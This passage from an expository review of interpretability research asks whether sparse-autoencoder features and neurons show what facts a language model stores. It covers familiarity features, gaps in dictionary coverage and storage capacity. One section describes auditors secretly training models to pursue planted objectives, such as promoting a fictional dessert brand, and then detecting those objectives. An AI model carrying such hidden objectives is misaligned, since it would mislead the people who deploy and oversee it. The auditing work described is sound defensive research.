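Setting one value for every question is a blunt test, since the feature differs from entity to entity. Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities of the same type and exchanged the feature's value within each pair. *Installation* copies the value from the unknown entity's prompt into the known entity's prompt, and checks whether the model starts to abstain. *Removal* copies the value the other way and checks whether it stops. Both results are fractions of the natural gap in abstention between the two kinds of question:

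$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in abstention on known-entity prompts}}{\text{natural gap}} \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\text{fall in abstention on unknown-entity prompts}}{\text{natural gap}}$$

In 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 30.4% of the known-entity questions and 58.1% of the unknown-entity ones, a gap of 27.7 points. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value raised abstention by 3.4 points, so $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 3.4 / 27.7, or 0.12. If the feature accounted for the whole gap, the ratio would be 1.

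*Rescue* is a second test of use. The researchers first damage the model's processing at an earlier layer, in a way that changes both the feature and the behavior. They leave the damage in place, restore only the feature at a later layer, and measure how much of the behavior returns. If most of it returns, the effect of the damage must have passed through the feature.

| What Che and Li exchanged or restored | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
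|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature (Gemma) | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature (Gemma) | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction (Gemma) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction (Llama) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features (Pythia) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The four results for the two published features are small but not very precise, and none differs clearly from zero. The 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34. The feature could therefore carry none of the difference or about a third of it, but the data seem to rule out that it carries most of it.

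The last row is a positive control, a case where the tests should find something. Earlier researchers had identified features in a very small model, Pythia 70M, that help it choose "is" after "the nurse" and "are" after "the nurses". Swapping these features' values reproduced nearly the whole difference on new nouns. The tests can therefore give high scores, at least for simple grammar and when 147 features are edited together across six layers. That edit changes much more than one feature at one token, so the result doesn't show how a good single feature would score.

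A closer comparison is Che and Li's edit, at one layer and one token, of a direction for refusing instructions in Gemma. Moving it to its average value on prompts that tell the model to refuse raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts. An edit within the ordinary range can therefore have a large effect in the same model, so the 1.5 points for the unknown-entity feature seems to reflect a real weakness of that feature.

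### One film, two names

Che and Li's most telling test for an auditor measures correct answers instead of abstention. It uses 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name, and the known-entity feature was also stronger on common names. These two results may suggest, but do not establish, that the feature gives the model access to what it has stored.

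They then copied activations from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the last token of the name improved accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full gain. Copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

So whatever links the name to the facts is present in that vector, at that token and layer, but the familiarity feature doesn't carry it. The feature tends to be strong in the same cases as the useful information, so it may indicate how much the model knows, but removing the feature doesn't remove that information.

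### What a weak result leaves open

The features may still affect the model's behavior. Che and Li point out that later parts of a model can compensate for an edit. If several components carry the same information, removing one may leave the behavior unchanged even though the model normally uses it. They think this could explain why removing the Llama direction had so little effect, even though installing it nearly reproduced the behavior.

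They included the two known–unknown directions, which they computed directly from average activations without a dictionary, to test whether the dictionary was to blame for the weak results. In Llama, installing the direction was nearly enough to reproduce the behavior, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction had a considerable effect, but installing it did not reproduce most of the behavior. Both directions did better than the dictionary features on at least one test, which suggests that the features capture familiarity only partially, but neither direction passed every test.

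Editing a single token is another limitation. When Che and Li removed the refusal direction at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 or 6 points, depending on the method, compared with 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token. Ferrando and colleagues' change to the weights, which greatly reduced refusals about unknown entities, was an edit of this broader kind, so the two studies are compatible. The model may depend on the unknown-entity direction across many layers but hardly at all on the feature's value at the one place where an auditor would read it.

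The results also depend on how a researcher writes a value into the model. With the grammar features, Che and Li tried a second method that matched the requested feature values far more exactly but reproduced less of the behavior. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The later layers take the residual stream as input, not the dictionary's feature values, so an edit can match the requested values almost perfectly and still be a worse imitation of what the model does.

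### Other models, other features

Two other 2026 studies found good detection but poor control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One dictionary feature at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. This was a different feature from Ferrando and colleagues', at a later layer, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. It shows that a feature can detect invented entities well without controlling refusal.

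Some of that detection may depend only on a name looking odd. The length of the name's vector, before the model's first layer had processed it, separated invented from real entities with 83% accuracy. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by spelling.

Galeone and colleagues mainly measured the angle between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. It was about 83 degrees in Gemma 2 2B, close to a right angle, and 78 to 83 degrees across four models. They tested whether this angle explains why detection doesn't lead to control and concluded that it doesn't. Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same angle and refused every invented entity. Detection directions built in different ways were also nearly at right angles to each other, so no single angle could settle the question. Most of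 their tests used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary probe, a difference within the margin of error. Steering that feature had no effect on refusals, but removing 200 features at once had a clear effect, well beyond that of removing 200 random ones. Vicentino then had Claude check the answers and found that the model was simply making more things up. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to none.

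That last result shows a limit of random controls, which many steering studies rely on. A larger effect than random features have shows that the chosen features matter somehow, but not that they do what their labels suggest. Sometimes the difference is also small. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered selected features in multiple-choice questions at three increasing strengths. The effect grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for random active features.

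### Do features track facts better than neurons do?

The features described so far represent familiarity in general. Others might be tied to particular facts, and Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* that features are better units than neurons for studying facts. They gave Gemma 2 2B and 9B a standard set of factual prompts, found the features most active on each, set them to zero and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Zeroing features from the residual stream after the MLP layer cut that probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as zeroing neurons that an earlier method had linked to the fact. Zeroing just one feature cut it by about 60%. A language model could also predict a feature's activity from a description much better than it could a neuron's.

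This shows that a few strong features matter a great deal to an answer, but not that they store the fact. If the strongest features at our prompt stood for "courtroom dramas" and "American films of the 1950s", removing them could easily leave the model unable to tell which film the prompt was about. It then could not name Lumet, and probably could not give the release date or the cast either.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features are specific to the facts they respond to, but they tested relations rather than single facts. They chose five relations, including employer and official language, and varied how many of 2,591 facts involved them. The matching features became steadily more active as the share rose and were inactive when it was zero, while neurons were active throughout. They avoided testing single facts because each one activates so few features that two facts could seem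 to activate different ones by chance. That is sensible, but it limits the evidence to kinds of fact. A feature that responds to employers in general would pass this test without distinguishing one person's employer from another's.

They then used features in FeatureEdit, a method meant to erase private information. They first trained the models on 1,500 invented facts, such as a made-up person's Social Security number, each with six versions of the question. To erase a fact, FeatureEdit finds the relevant features, uses the dictionary to identify the parts of the MLP layer each one involves most strongly, and sets the corresponding weights to zero. The neuron method they compared it with erases all of a neuron's outgoing weights.

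After FeatureEdit, the models failed to give the private answer about 80% of the time, compared with 65% after the neuron method. When the questions were reworded, the rates were about 70% and 25%. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after FeatureEdit, compared with 20% after the neuron method.

These are clear improvements, but from a poor starting point. The models still gave away the secret in nearly a third of reworded questions, and they got about 30% of unrelated questions wrong, which is a lot of damage for an edit that is supposed to be precise. The facts were also ones the models had only just learned, and these may be easier to isolate than a fact picked up from thousands of web pages. Chen and colleagues themselves call their way of getting from features back to weights suboptimal. (Whether a failure to answer proves that a fact has gone is a separate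 problem.)

### When a model learns new facts

Training a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. Researchers can use this effect to see how features change as a model's knowledge changes. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven equal-sized sets of questions and answers, with the share of facts new to the model ranging from 0 to 100%. The higher the share, the fewer held-out questions the models answered correctly. After long training, Llama scored 33.3% when none of the training facts were new and 17.8% when all of them were.

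They then looked for features in the middle layer that rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts went up, and steered them one at a time in the worst model. The best single feature brought Llama from 17.8% back to 23.8%. Across the three models, the best feature closed a fifth to two-fifths of the gap, while features without such a trend helped very little or did harm. The model trained on familiar facts could also answer between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts. Steering one feature can't have supplied hundreds of separate answers, so the weights must have held many of them all along. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that at least some of the forgetting was a loss of access.

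Ferrando and colleagues label an entity unknown when the model fails every question about it, but a model can fail because it can no longer retrieve facts it still stores. A known-entity feature trained on such labels, or selected using them, may therefore track what the model can currently recall rather than what it has stored.

The features that restored the answers were also broad. In Llama, two of the most effective were active on places, such as cities and countries, and the restored facts were mostly about capitals, countries and countries of origin. An auditor who saw these features shift after training could suspect that the model's recall of geography had changed, but would not learn whether it could still name the country where a particular film was made.

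The most effective steering strengths pushed the features well past their levels in the model trained on familiar facts. By Che and Li's standard, this is evidence of control, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues likewise say they have not shown that these directions are the mechanism of forgetting.

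## If no feature for something is found, does the model lack the knowledge?

If an auditor searches a dictionary for an obscure film and finds no feature for it, that is only weak evidence that the model never learned about the film. Models can answer questions about many things that have no feature of their own in the dictionaries researchers have built.

### The London boroughs

The best-known test of this dates from May 2024 and used Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their feature dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as cities or physicists. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming one member of a family, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five strongest features on the last token. Sonnet labelled each feature, and a human judge decided whether any of the five labels singled out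 the concept. A label for mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. That left around a dozen of the 32 boroughs with no identified feature, although the model had clearly stored information about them.

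The search may have missed some features because it covered only the five strongest at one token. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal affected the answer most, but they ranked only 97th and 70th in strength across the prompt. Still, Templeton and colleagues attributed the missing borough features mainly to an incomplete dictionary, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features.

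### Rare concepts seldom get a feature

They also measured which concepts the dictionaries missed, using 100–200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was consistently slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

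where a live feature is one that isn't dead. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. In the largest, a concept therefore needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens.

How dictionaries learn may be part of the explanation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that a feature's average training signal is proportional to the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. Suppose the second most common feature is active half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Under ordinary gradient descent, the rarest of a million such features would take at least a million times as long as the most common one to reduce its error by the same proportion.

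Now take a little-known film whose director the model's training text names 100 times in 10 trillion tokens. That is one mention per

$$\frac{10^{13}}{100} = 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

or one per 100 billion. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about 100 billion live features to have an even chance of containing one for this fact, some 8,000 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. If the residual stream had 4,000 dimensions, the feature directions alone would take up 400 trillion numbers.

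This calculation extrapolates a rule about concepts to facts, and to frequencies far below those in the study. Nobody has shown that dictionaries of any size give individual facts their own features, so the calculation is best taken as an illustration of scale. It is also unclear whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training text or in the text used to train the dictionaries. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other.

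Most things a model could know about are rare in its training data. In the training corpus behind *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for studying how models acquire knowledge, 99.7% of entities fall outside the most frequent group.

### Later measurements of coverage

More recent work has measured coverage where researchers know what the activations should contain, most clearly in board games. A model trained on transcripts of chess games is given only the moves, but it learns to track the pieces, and researchers can compare its activations with the actual board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, summarises experiments of this kind by Karvonen and colleagues. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at reading properties of the board from the activations, while single features from the best dictionaries scored only 0.48. The activations contained the information, but the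 dictionaries had no clean feature for much of it.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with labelled attributes of birds in photographs and found no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which few birds in the collection have. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used satellite data and counted how many of 159 reference classes at least one feature could detect with an AUROC of 0.60 or more. The original activations covered 151 classes and the trained dictionaries 111 to 146. An untrained dictionary with random directions covered 120, so much of a coverage count like this can arise by chance.

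Although none of these models is a language model, the pattern is much the same as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where dictionaries recovered mainly the most common directions. So the borough result was probably not specific to Sonnet or its dictionaries.

### Knowledge without a feature of its own

Several general features can jointly specify something that has no feature of its own. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. In the same way, features for courtroom dramas, the 1950s and Henry Fonda could identify 12 Angry Men. The chess experiments suggest that a search for single features can miss a lot. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the board with a score of 0.85 when they used every feature that was a reliable sign of a given property, instead of judging features one at a time.

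A general feature can also fail to activate because a more specific one already covers its meaning, as with "starts with the letter L" on the word "lion". Researchers call this *absorption*, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the direction $w_1$ stands for "American film" and $w_2$, at a right angle to it, for "12 Angry Men". Both have length 1, and the activation at the title is $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary whose second feature points along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can rebuild the same vector with that feature alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The lower penalty favors the second dictionary during training.

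In that dictionary, the "American film" feature is active on other American films but not on 12 Angry Men. This doesn't show that the model fails to recognise the film as American, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), another survey, warns against that kind of inference. Newer designs reduce the problem. In one test of whether features from Gemma 2 2B capture the first letter of a word, a design called Matryoshka lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05.

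The knowledge may also be in the reconstruction error, where no feature can show it. Larger dictionaries leave less out, but perhaps never nothing. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition* quotes a fitted curve for the share of variance that a dictionary with $n$ features leaves unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

With a million features this comes to about 22%, and extrapolation from the sizes tested suggests it would never fall below 18.6%. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes only part of the error to features the dictionary has not yet learned.

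The most basic problem is that a fact is a relation between concepts. A dictionary might contain one feature for 12 Angry Men and another for Sidney Lumet even if the model had never linked the two. The model might also have stored the link even if the dictionary had neither feature. The link is in the weights, and the activations reveal it only when a prompt makes the model use it. For example, the Kobe Bryant prompt mentions neither California nor the Lakers, but features for both were active, so the weights must have supplied the connection. Templeton and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat cherry-picked. An auditor looking for a fact should therefore look for this kind of activation pattern on suitable prompts rather than for an entry in the list of features.

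A missing feature is still weak evidence of missing knowledge, because models also store less about rare things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models of many sizes on questions from seven levels of obscurity. Larger models answered more of the obscure questions, and Li describes each model as having a frequency below which it does not retain facts. When asked about computer scientists with 10–50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name their field and one real piece of their work. But models seem to store things at far lower frequencies than a dictionary needs to give them a feature, and the London boroughs without features fall between the two thresholds.

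A probe can help tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the dictionary failed to capture it. In the chess study, probes had trouble with 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and the dictionaries also did worst on those. The missing features in that case probably reflected concepts the model represented poorly.

### When a feature reflects the text

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model knows something because the dictionary has a feature for it. The features depend on the text the dictionary's makers ran through the model as well as on the model itself.

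In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data while keeping the model and training settings fixed. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they compared each smaller run with a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched one in the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, even though reconstructions were already close to the larger run's. Some of the mismatch may be unrelated to data, since Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features even between dictionaries trained on the same text. When Ghosh and colleagues chose unusually varied activations as training data instead of random ones, labels fitted the features better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

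Researchers sometimes exploit this dependence. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised dictionaries that capture rare concepts from a particular domain. An auditor could train one on film reviews and would probably find more film features than before, even though the model had learned nothing new.

A feature's label can include information that the feature itself doesn't represent. A feature for courtroom dramas might be labelled "Sidney Lumet" if the passages used for labelling mentioned such films mostly in essays about him. The language model that writes the labels can also add facts that the audited model lacks. Given passages about 12 Angry Men, Serpico and Network, it might write "films directed by Sidney Lumet" even though the feature responds to American dramas of any kind.

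One useful check is to also train a dictionary on a model with random weights. In the chess study, single features from such dictionaries scored 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the trained model, so most of the score reflected what the model had learned. Another score was misleading. Features in the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, seemed to rebuild it with a score of 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares. The features had done well largely because many pieces hadn't moved. *Feature Superposition* found no equivalent check in the language-model benchmarks it discusses.

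### Counting features and counting bits

The size of a dictionary can also be compared with estimates of how much a model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies, with facts such as a person's birthday and employer. It calculated the minimum number of bits needed to encode the facts at the accuracy each model reached, then divided by the number of parameters (the model's weights) to get about 2 bits per parameter. This estimate measures facts that a model can use to answer questions, under favourable conditions in which it saw each fact about 1,000 times.

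With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2. Whether a model retains our little-known film's director after 100 mentions could therefore depend a good deal on the rest of the training text.

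Morris and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How much can language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained the models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from, so anything a model could reproduce had to be memorised. The estimate covers everything memorised, whether or not the model could use it to answer a question.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Picking one director out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so there would be room for roughly 800 million facts of that kind. That is nearly 70 times the number of live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary. (Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size, so this compares two different models.)

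The ratio gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't measure the share of the model's knowledge that the dictionary misses. Bits measure how much information the weights hold, while researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, and one feature can take part in many facts. A dictionary can also have far more features than the data has. *Feature Superposition* describes an artificial case from Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two true features. For a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

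The capacity figures may change too. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models for up to 40,000 passes over random facts. The number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with the width of its residual stream, and they suggest that earlier estimates understate what language models can hold. But they tested at most 49,920 facts, and their scaling result leaves out the table of token vectors, which grew with the number of facts and could hold much of the information.

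### Inventories built from dictionaries

Some researchers have tried to turn dictionaries into organised inventories. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (April 2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, ran a biology textbook through a model with public dictionaries of about 65,000 features each. They kept features that were much more typical of this book than of a history and a geology textbook, and discarded those without a clear biological meaning. They then linked features that tend to be active in the same sentences. If $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the numbers of sentences in which features $a$ and $b$ are active, and $C_{ab}$ is the number in which both are, the strength of the link is

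$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_a + C_b - C_{ab}}$$

If one feature is active in 40 sentences and another in 30, and both are active in 20 of the same sentences, the link between them is 20/50, or 0.4, where 50 is the number of sentences in which at least one is active. A second graph shows how features at one layer contribute to features at the next. Automated labels describe the links in both graphs.

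The graphs reproduced much of the book's organisation into chapters, although the filtering had already used chapter boundaries. They seem useful as a map of the biological concepts that are active while the model reads, but they have a serious weakness as an inventory of stored facts, because the textbook supplies the facts. If features for mitochondria and energy are often active together, that may simply be because the book discusses them together. Winnicki and colleagues say that they are not extracting a graph of facts about named entities.

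*Reference feature atlases* are meant to save auditors from building and labelling a new dictionary for every model. Wu and Che (July 2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on four models at once. To add a fifth model, they run the same text through all five and fit a linear map from the feature strengths in the original four to the new model's activations. The atlas left 31–53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on and 59% in a newly added Mistral model. A second atlas left 73% unexplained in a newly added Qwen model.

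The strengths come from the original four models, so an active atlas feature doesn't by itself show that the new model represents the concept. Wu and Che therefore require further evidence, such as an effect on the new model's behaviour. They also train a second dictionary on what the atlas fails to reconstruct. To test it, they secretly trained the Mistral and Qwen models to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six cases, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary matched the planted objective. What a dictionary leaves out can therefore include what an auditor is looking for, at least when someone has recently trained it into the model.

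Asking the model directly uncovers much more rare knowledge. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) built an inventory of about 1.6 million entities from a language model's answers, and 83.6% of them occur fewer than five times in the inventory. Of 1,000 sampled entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. Some of those are presumably real but obscure, while the model may have invented others, so an auditor needs to check such an inventory against outside sources before treating its entries as knowledge.

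## Can a single fact be found in the weights?

Features describe activations, so they can reveal the link between *12 Angry Men* and its director, Sidney Lumet, only when a prompt activates it. An auditor who could inspect the weights directly would not have to think of the right prompt.

In the simplest case, as in Beckmann's basketball example, a layer multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix that stores a single link:

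$$W = u v^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx = (v \cdot x)\, u$$

Here $v$ is the direction for the film and $u$ is the direction for its director. If $x$ has no component along $v$, the output is zero, so it doesn't reveal the link between the film and its director.

A real matrix is the sum of a great many links, and training keeps only the sum. Consider the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

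A two-by-two weight matrix could store two links, one from (1, 0) to itself and one from (0, 1) to itself. But links from (0.6, 0.8) to itself and from (−0.8, 0.6) to itself add up to the same four numbers, so an auditor can't tell from the matrix alone which pair it stores. They have to know which directions the model uses, and that usually means going back to the activations. Most attempts to find facts in weights have therefore started from a fact the researchers already knew and a prompt that gets the model to state it.

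### Early attempts to locate facts

The best-known attempt is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a search method called *causal tracing*. It runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal, and the model answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model no longer gives that answer. In the third, they keep the noise but copy back some activations from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information used to produce the answer.

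Meng and colleagues tested about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found that the middle MLP layers had a strong effect at the subject's last token. They measured this effect by restoring MLP outputs over a window of ten layers, so the result can identify a region of the model but not a single layer.

They then tried to change facts in that region with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP's output matrix as a lookup table that turns a key $k$ (the layer's inner activity at the subject's last token) into a value $v$ (the vector it adds). To give the key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$, ROME computes

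$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited weight matrix $\hat{W}$ by the key $k_*$ gives exactly the new value $v_*$. The edit uses the matrix $C$, which summarises the keys from ordinary text, to keep changes to the outputs for those keys small. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found almost no relation between where causal tracing located a fact and where editing it succeeded. The choice of layer predicted success quite well, but the tracing result for the fact added hardly anything, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. ROME's success therefore doesn't establish that tracing had found where the facts were stored. A successful edit shows that an answer can be written at that layer, but the original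 answer may be stored elsewhere and outweighed by the new term.

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of about 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup to five early MLP layers with roughly 50,000 neurons. A probe could pick out the sport from the output of these layers at the end of the athlete's name, but the team could not explain how the neurons got from the name to the sport. They suspected there might be no readable steps in between. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network that has memorised the pairing has no obvious intermediate concept to compute. They suggested that researchers could often treat the lookup as a black box and study its output.

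### The 2026 case for neurons

Three publications in the autumn of 2026 argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a "pole". Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in October that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

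Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The older tool missed this because it only used the preceding text. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata says, depends on how many weak activations one counts.

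The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. A judge model using these descriptions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

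A small share of the neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire study's rule also keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%, if we count the one expert the study left untouched, which processes every token. So even with a perfect label for every neuron, an auditor would have to read a very long list of labels for a single token in a large model.

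### A neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) looks specifically at facts, whereas the Goodfire results describe neurons in general. Shone and Dunlap did the work in an Anthropic research programme.

Most earlier studies described a neuron by the text that activates it, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Each MLP neuron multiplies one fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the *J-lens*, a tool that converts a vector from a middle layer into the form the last layer uses and lists the tokens it favours. The conversion is based on how changes in the middle layer affect the output, averaged over many prompts and token positions. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) notes one weakness of the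 J-lens, which is that a concept's name may take several tokens. Shone and Dunlap then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

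One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron does not mention John. The neuron acts through negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

The two facts share only the name John, so a researcher who studied only the prompts might see no pattern in what activates this neuron. But its output is consistent, and it could well help the model recall many other facts whose answer is John.

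### Deleting and counting facts that share neurons

Suppose a developer wants to remove one fact from this model, the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Switching off neuron 2760 would also weaken "John" as an answer about the password cracker. It might not remove the fact either, because other neurons support the same answer.

Similarly, suppose that ten neurons each raise the score of "Lumet" by 1 point for our film, and that Lumet leads the next director by 6.5 points. Switching off any six leaves Lumet in first place, and switching off a seventh changes the answer. Someone who tested the ten neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, but switching off all ten would damage whatever other facts they support.

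Counting has a similar problem, because the number of neurons with a clear function is a very poor guide to the number of facts stored. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of storage capacity, it has room for about 2,000 facts per neuron, if each takes about as much space as recording who directed a film. The model probably stores far fewer, but even 1% of that would be 20 facts per neuron, and more if each fact involves several neurons.

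Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, which would help anyone who wants to explain an answer. An auditor who runs the 12 Angry Men prompt might find neurons that add representations of courtroom dramas, film directors and the name Sidney, and could trace how they lead to "Lumet". That would improve on the 2023 attempt without requiring a dictionary. The trace might also help expose a lucky guess, if the only neurons involved stood for American films of the 1950s.

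But one can also read the result as a limit. Neurons, like features, can stand for concepts that the model has never linked. For example, a neuron that adds "John" could exist in a model that had never encountered the Gospels. An auditor sees the link only when a prompt activates the right neurons together. Both readings fit the evidence, but this one matters more for an auditor who wants to know whether a model holds a fact that nobody has asked about.

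### Describing features without running any text

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a feature dictionary's own weights to describe its features without running any text through the model. They compared each feature's decoder direction with the table the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. This shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Comparing the encoder direction with the model's input table shows which tokens tend to activate the feature.

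Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were close in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met this definition. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples, but the pattern across layers remained when they varied the cut-offs.

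The descriptions also predicted effects on the model's output. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model and layer, while removing a comparable feature that had failed the test changed it by 0.02 to 0.13 points.

An auditor could use this method to find a feature that promotes "Lumet", but the feature would not show which films lead the model to that name. A feature that promotes the titles of Lumet's films would be more useful, but it might fail the test because the titles are spelled so differently.

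### Splitting the weights into parts

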